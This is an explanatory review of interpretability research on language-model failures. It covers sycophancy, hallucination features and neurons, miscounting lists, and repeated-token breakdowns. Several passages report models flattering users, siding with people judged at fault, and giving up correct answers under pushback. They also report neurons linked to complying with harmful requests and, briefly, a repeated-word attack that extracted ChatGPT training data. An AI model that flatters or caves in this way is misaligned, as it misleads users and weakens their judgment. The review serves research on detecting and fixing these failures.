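Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms users themselves, including their actions and self-image. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The community had judged every one of these posters to be at fault,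 but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

A model can be socially sycophantic while disagreeing with what the user says. If a user writes, "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts the user but still reassures them. A test that counts agreement with stated beliefs would miss this, and so might a penalty on agreement like the one Shapira and colleagues propose.

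Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. In an earlier version of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality.

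These ratings help explain why the users who tried OpenAI's update liked it, and why training on user feedback could encourage sycophancy. But the study tested 11 finished models and not their base models, so it can't show which stage of training made them so affirming.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for differences inside models between three behaviors: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. Most of their prompts were simple sums and factual questions that the model could answer correctly when the user expressed no view. For each behavior, they took the difference between the model's average activations with and without it, which gives a direction in activation space.

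In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false ones were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. The model therefore seems to represent agreeing with a false claim differently from agreeing with a true one, even though its output can be the same.

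The researchers then added each direction to the activations, a method called steering, to see whether they could change one behavior at a time. In Qwen3-30B, steering toward false agreement changed how often it occurred by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the largest effect on either of the other behaviors averaged 1.0 point. Steering was less selective in Llama 3.1 8B, where using the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points but also changed another behavior by 7.9.

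It was weaker still in longer, more natural conversations. Steering toward false agreement made Qwen3-30B give in to the user earlier, as expected, while steering toward true agreement had almost no effect on when it gave in. But both increased the average number of times the model reversed its position per conversation by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10.

Separate directions in a trained model don't rule out a common cause in training. A reward that favored pleasing users could teach a model both to agree and to praise, even if the model represented the two separately. A better test would be to penalize only false agreement during training and measure whether the model's praise also declined.

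Models differ even when only agreement is considered. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In each conversation, the model first corrected a false claim or took a neutral position on an opinion, and the user then pushed back. The researchers trained probes to recognize when the model gave in on one kind of question and tested them on both. A score of 0.5 means the probe does no better than chance, and 1 means it perfectly separates the cases where the model gave in from those where it didn't.

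| Model | Facts, probe trained on facts | Facts, probe trained on opinions | Opinions, probe trained on opinions | Opinions, probe trained on facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

Probes trained on either factual or opinion questions worked nearly as well on the other kind in Gemma, but much worse in Llama. The steering directions for the two kinds were also similar in Gemma (cosine similarity 0.84) but not in Llama (−0.11). Baez and colleagues warn that the facts and opinions datasets may still differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy, which would make the two kinds look more distinct than they are.

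The difference affected how well steering could reduce sycophancy in Llama. With one direction learned from both kinds of question, the researchers could only lower the rate to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions without spoiling too many responses. With a separate direction for each kind, they could lower it to 9% and 7%.

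## Can a failure be traced to a few neurons or one circuit?

Steering a model away from sycophancy changes its behavior without showing where the behavior comes from. Some researchers make the stronger claim that a few neurons, or one circuit, produce a failure. A circuit is a group of connected units that together carry out one computation. Evidence for such a claim usually comes from four steps:

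1. Record the model's activations on prompts that it gets right and on prompts that it gets wrong.
2. Find the units whose activations differ most between the two groups.
3. Amplify or suppress those units on new prompts.
4. Count the errors that disappear and the new ones that appear, and check whether changing randomly chosen units does the same.

The first two steps can produce a good error detector even if the units have no effect on the answer. The last two steps test for that effect, but they can miss it if other layers compensate for a suppressed unit.

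The units can be neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and researchers call each direction $d_j$ a feature. Most features have an activation $a_j(x)$ of zero at any given token. Steering with a feature adds $\alpha d_j$ to $x$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

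### Features that respond to familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about the person or thing in a question. They asked Gemma 2 2B for facts about basketball players, movies, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known entities that did.

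They then scored each feature by how well it separated the two groups in its weakest category, and picked the one with the highest score so that it would work for all four categories. They found a feature for unknown names by doing the same in reverse. The known-name feature responds to "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-name feature responds to "20 Angry Men" and to the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

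Both features came from the base model, but they also affected the chat version. On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-name feature made the chat model decline almost every time. Steering with the known-name feature slightly reduced how often it declined. Removing the unknown-name direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream made the model decline far less often. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

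Steering also caused errors. Amplifying the unknown-name feature made the model refuse to answer a question about a well-known basketball player, while amplifying the known-name feature led it to make up facts about a player who doesn't exist. The features seem to work partly through attention. Later attention heads normally retrieve facts from the position of the name, and the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to that position.

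Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLPs with an approximation built from 30 million features and traced how these features influenced each other on particular prompts. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model said it had no record of such a person. The tracing suggested three parts to this behavior:

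- A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something.
- Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group.
- Features for known entities and known answers suppress it, which lets the model answer questions about someone like Michael Jordan.

Amplifying the known-answer features made the model name an apparently random sport for Batkin. Suppressing them for the question about Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".

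This circuit may explain some hallucinations. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, so the familiar name may have blocked a refusal even though the model lacked the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

On this account, the circuit explains why the model answers when it should decline, but not why it lacks the fact or why it produces a plausible guess once it starts to answer. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the guessing to pretraining.

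The evidence comes from a few prompts, so it doesn't show how often the circuit causes hallucinations. The researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to set the features far beyond their usual values, and amplifying the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have probably found "only a part of the story".

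### Do models use these features at their normal strength?

Ferrando and colleagues also steered the model very strongly, adding a vector about twice as long as the one already there. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the same two features matter at the values they normally take. They first reproduced the steering result on 400 questions about unknown entities, raising abstention from 33% to 79%.

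They then set the unknown-name feature to a chosen value only at the last token of the name. A value near the top of its normal range raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance, while a value above any seen on ordinary prompts raised it by 12 points. A feature can therefore affect a behavior when set to an extreme value, yet have little effect on it in normal use.

Another test compared two names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and the abbreviation "BFP4F". The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name than with the rare one. Copying the whole internal vector from the common name into the question with the rare name recovered 10.6 points. Copying only the value of the known-name feature changed accuracy by −0.2 points, so the useful information was at that position but not in this feature.

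Che and Li also exchanged feature values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Let $Y_K$ be the abstention rate on known entities and $Y_U$ the rate on unknown ones. Let $Y_{K \leftarrow U}$ be the rate on known entities when the feature takes its value from the matched unknown entity, and $Y_{U \leftarrow K}$ the reverse. Then

$$\text{installed} = \frac{Y_{K \leftarrow U} - Y_K}{Y_U - Y_K}, \qquad \text{removed} = \frac{Y_U - Y_{U \leftarrow K}}{Y_U - Y_K}$$

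If a feature fully accounted for the difference, both would be 100%. The table includes two directions that Che and Li computed by subtracting average activations on known entities from those on unknown ones, or the reverse. The last row, for comparison, is a set of features that a small model uses to match a verb to a singular or plural subject.

| What the researchers exchanged | Model | Installed | Removed |
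|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Difference between known and unknown entities | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Difference between known and unknown entities | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| 147 features for verb agreement | Pythia 70M | 95% | 95% |

In Gemma, abstention was 27.7 points higher on unknown entities than on known ones. Installing the unknown-name feature's value reproduced 12% of that gap, or about 3.4 points. None of the four single-feature results was clearly different from zero.

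The verb agreement result shows that a limited set of features can account for nearly all of a behavior, at least for a simple grammatical choice in a model with 70 million parameters. It also shows that the test can detect such a set.

The low removal figures are weaker evidence than the low installation figures, because Che and Li changed the features at only one position. In a separate test, setting a "refusal direction" to zero at one position lowered a model's refusals of instructions by 5 points, while removing it from every layer and position lowered them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-name direction throughout the model. The direction may therefore matter for abstention even though its value at the name's last token has little effect.

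Other follow-ups have produced mixed results. Che and Li cite a 2026 replication on Qwen by Caio Vicentino, in which steering with one feature did not improve calibration and suppressing several features increased hallucination. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which adapted the approach to Polish, reports that steering can suppress abstention as easily as induce it. It also warns that models that abstain on unfamiliar names will serve users worse when they ask about obscure people and places.

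### Hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, worked with individual neurons. They gave six models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA and sampled ten answers to each. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. For each neuron, they measured how much it contributed to its layer's output while the model was writing the answer:

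$$c_j = \frac{\lVert z_j w_j \rVert}{\lVert \sum_k z_k w_k \rVert}$$

Here $z_j$ is the neuron's activation and $w_j$ is the vector through which it writes to the residual stream. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to predict hallucination from these contributions, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-neurons".

The H-neurons made up 0.01 to 0.35 of every thousand neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the share was 0.10 per thousand, or about 35 of some 348,000 neurons. On new trivia questions, classifiers that used the H-neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions and usually on questions about invented things. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose classifier was right on 43.1% of questions about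 invented things, compared with 50.6% for the one that used random neurons.

To test for causation, Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often each model accepted a false premise, followed a misleading passage, gave up a correct answer when challenged, or complied with a harmful request. Compliance generally rose as the factor increased, although not steadily in every model. They concluded that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of truth or safety.

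These four tests don't measure how often a model invents facts when answering an ordinary question. In the test with misleading passages, the prompt asks the model to answer from the passage, so following the passage is arguably correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough to control hallucination without making the model less helpful.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Detection worked again. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the Gemma classifier scored 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions people typed into a search engine.

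Suppressing the neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2% and MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Cavus and colleagues interpret these statistically significant drops as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But their significance test compares suppression only with the unmodified model. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers also lowered Gemma's accuracy, to 48.2%, which accounts for 1.4 of the 2.4 points lost.

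The drop is also hard to interpret because the researchers counted refusals as incorrect. The model may have given more false answers, or it may have declined questions it could have answered. They also suppressed only nine neurons in Gemma, far fewer than Gao and colleagues had identified in the same model.

Their other tests show why it is hard to identify the "hallucination neurons". If two neurons carry the same information, a classifier with this kind of penalty tends to keep one and discard the other almost arbitrarily. Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 were strongly correlated with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. Resampling the training questions changed the selection considerably, and no neuron was selected for all three sets.

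The classifiers also perform much worse outside factual questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained them on six kinds of task in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On the same scale, the average score was 0.78 on new examples of the same task and 0.56 on other tasks. Scores dropped in all five models.

Some of those tasks, such as judging the sentiment of financial news and finding security flaws in code, test hallucination only loosely, because any wrong label counted as a hallucination. Poor transfer from trivia to such tasks is evidence against a single neural signature for all errors, but it is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that the classifiers transfer between sets of factual questions. H-neurons can help detect false answers to short factual questions, but in Cavus and colleagues' tests, suppressing the neurons made the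 models slightly less accurate.

### Seven models miscount the same lists in different ways

Counting the items in a list is a good test of whether models share one faulty mechanism, because researchers can give every model the same prompts. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven models how many items were in a bracketed list and told them to reply with only a number. The 1,300 lists had 3 to 15 items and were of five kinds, including common English words, rare words and random strings of consonants and digits.

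The table shows accuracy on two of the five kinds of list. The even–odd gap covers all five kinds and is accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items minus accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15.

| Model | Common words | Random strings | Even–odd gap | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | +40 points | A nearby even number for an odd length |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 45% | 70% | +39 points | The same, and usually too low |
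| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | +36 points | A nearby even number for an odd length |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | +24 points | The same, and usually too low |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | +10 points | Usually too high |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | +5 points | A few mid-sized numbers, such as 8, 9 and 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | −24 points | Almost always too low |

In one extreme case, with common words, Qwen 2.5 32B was right on every list of 10 items but on only 5% of lists with 11, where it tended to answer "12".

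Neither tokenization nor attention dispersion predicts these results. All seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, even though the strings had about four times as many tokens per item in the longest lists. The extra tokens should have made the strings harder to count and spread the model's attention more thinly. The strings were also easier to tell apart, so the result doesn't rule out every explanation based on the input. But if the errors came from attention thinning out as lists grew, accuracy should decline with length, and instead it rises and falls between even and odd numbers.

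When a model answered incorrectly, the correct count was usually still present inside it. Ait Hou and colleagues trained probes on the last layer's activations at the position where the model gives its answer. For incorrect answers, these probes recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Probes trained to read out the model's own answer recovered the wrong number it gave only 40% to 76% of the time.

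This suggests that the error happens when the model turns its count into an answer, as with the letter counts that late layers fail to pass on. But the probes had learned from lists of the same lengths as the ones they were tested on. A probe trained only on lists of up to 10 items never gave the right count for longer ones, so the internal signal may be less like a general counter than the high scores suggest.

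The researchers then tried to repair the last stage. In the Qwen models, a late MLP seemed to push the answer toward the wrong number, so they multiplied the MLP's output by −0.5, which reverses its direction and halves its size. This fixed six of eight Qwen examples in an early trial, but on errors not used to choose the best layer, it corrected 20% of Qwen 32B's wrong answers for odd-length lists and 25% of Qwen 14B's. In Gemma 27B, which also tends to replace odd numbers with even ones, it corrected only 5.5%.

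The repair also caused new errors. It fixed 84 answers and broke 182 when applied globally in Qwen 32B. The correction rates of 20% and 25% don't include these new errors, because they count only lists that the model had already got wrong. A practical repair would need a way to tell in advance which answers to change.

Steering the activations toward the average for the correct count could fix more errors, including 28% of Gemma's, but did similar damage. Gemma's accuracy on lists it had previously counted correctly fell from 100% to 35%.

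Changing the prompt worked far better. When asked to list the items before giving the total, Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B were right at least 97% of the time on both even and odd lengths, so they could count the lists. Training is probably one reason their direct answers failed. With common words, the base version of Qwen 32B already did 47 points better on even lengths than on odd ones, and the gap widened to 77 points after instruction tuning. The study did not identify the training data responsible.

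### The 9.11 mistake and the repeated-word failure

In 2024, language models often said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, linked this mistake in Llama 3.1 8B to neurons associated with Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. The link is plausible because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8. Suppressing such neurons led the model to answer correctly.

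Transluce took its neuron labels from a model with 8 billion parameters, which Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* to describe every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. The descriptions matched a human expert's on automated measures of quality. But a neuron labeled "Bible verses" may also have other functions, and suppressing the neuron changes those too.

A reader's comment on the announcement *Introducing Transluce* describes a similar repair. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no r's. Using Transluce's tool, the reader found that neurons related to currency and Indian cities were active, apparently because "Rs" is also an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, the model correctly counted two r's.

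A single corrected prompt is weak evidence about the cause. A change that made the model choose the other number would also fix the comparison of 9.11 and 9.8, but it would make the model get the comparison of 9.11 and 9.1 wrong, where 9.11 is larger. Testing the explanation takes many comparisons of both kinds, with random neurons as a control. The list-counting repair, for example, looked promising until the researchers counted the answers it made wrong.

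A model asked to repeat one word many times may eventually switch to unrelated text. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues used such requests to make ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Itay Yona and colleagues, 2025) links the failure to attention sinks.

A simplified calculation shows why repetition could interfere with the circuit that creates a sink. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so a head in the first layer outputs that token's own contribution, $v$. After many copies of one word, almost all of the attention falls on identical tokens. If $w$ is the small weight left for the rest of the text, and $u$ is the average of what that text contributes, the head outputs

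$$(1 - w)\,v + w\,u$$

If the position encoding affects only the attention weights, then as the word is repeated more times, $w$ shrinks toward zero and the head's output approaches $v$, which is what the head would produce if the word came first. Later layers may then treat the repeated words as first tokens and turn them into attention sinks, which disrupts the repetition.

This account predicts which other inputs should cause failures, which a list of suspicious neurons does not. Yona and colleagues found sequences without simple repetition that disrupted the same circuit, and reported that a targeted change to the model fixed the failure without reducing overall performance. Models with almost no attention sink, such as Qiu and colleagues' gated models, would provide an independent test, since they should be much less prone to this failure if the explanation is right.

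### What transfers from one model to another

Methods for detecting errors transfer between models better than the neurons they identify. Researchers can train a new classifier for each model, but a numbered neuron in one model generally has no counterpart in a separately trained model. Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B are a partial exception because they share most of their training. Cavus and colleagues selected nine neurons in Gemma using trivia and seven in MedGemma using biomedical questions, and three neurons were in both sets.

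Two models that behave alike may rely on different mechanisms. Llama and Gemma both abstain more often on unfamiliar names, but Che and Li found that installing the internal difference between known and unknown names had a large effect in Llama and a small one in Gemma. Removing that difference had a small effect in Llama and a large one in Gemma. Llama may store the same information in several places, so that removing one copy changes little.

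Even models from the same family can fail differently. On longer lists, Gemma 2 9B tends to give one mid-sized number whatever the true length, so it does better on some odd lengths than on even ones. Gemma 2 27B shows the reverse pattern. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B both count too low.

Ait Hou and colleagues also tried to predict where their repair would work. It seemed to help most in models whose wrong answers clustered on a few numbers. Mistral Small 24B's errors were more spread out, so the researchers predicted that the repair would do almost nothing. Instead, it corrected 28% of the target errors, more than in either Qwen model.

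A circuit traced on one prompt may not apply to other prompts, even in the same model. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the mechanisms they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku also operate beyond their examples, but say they can't guarantee it. They write that even when their method worked, it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can miss steps involved in forming them.
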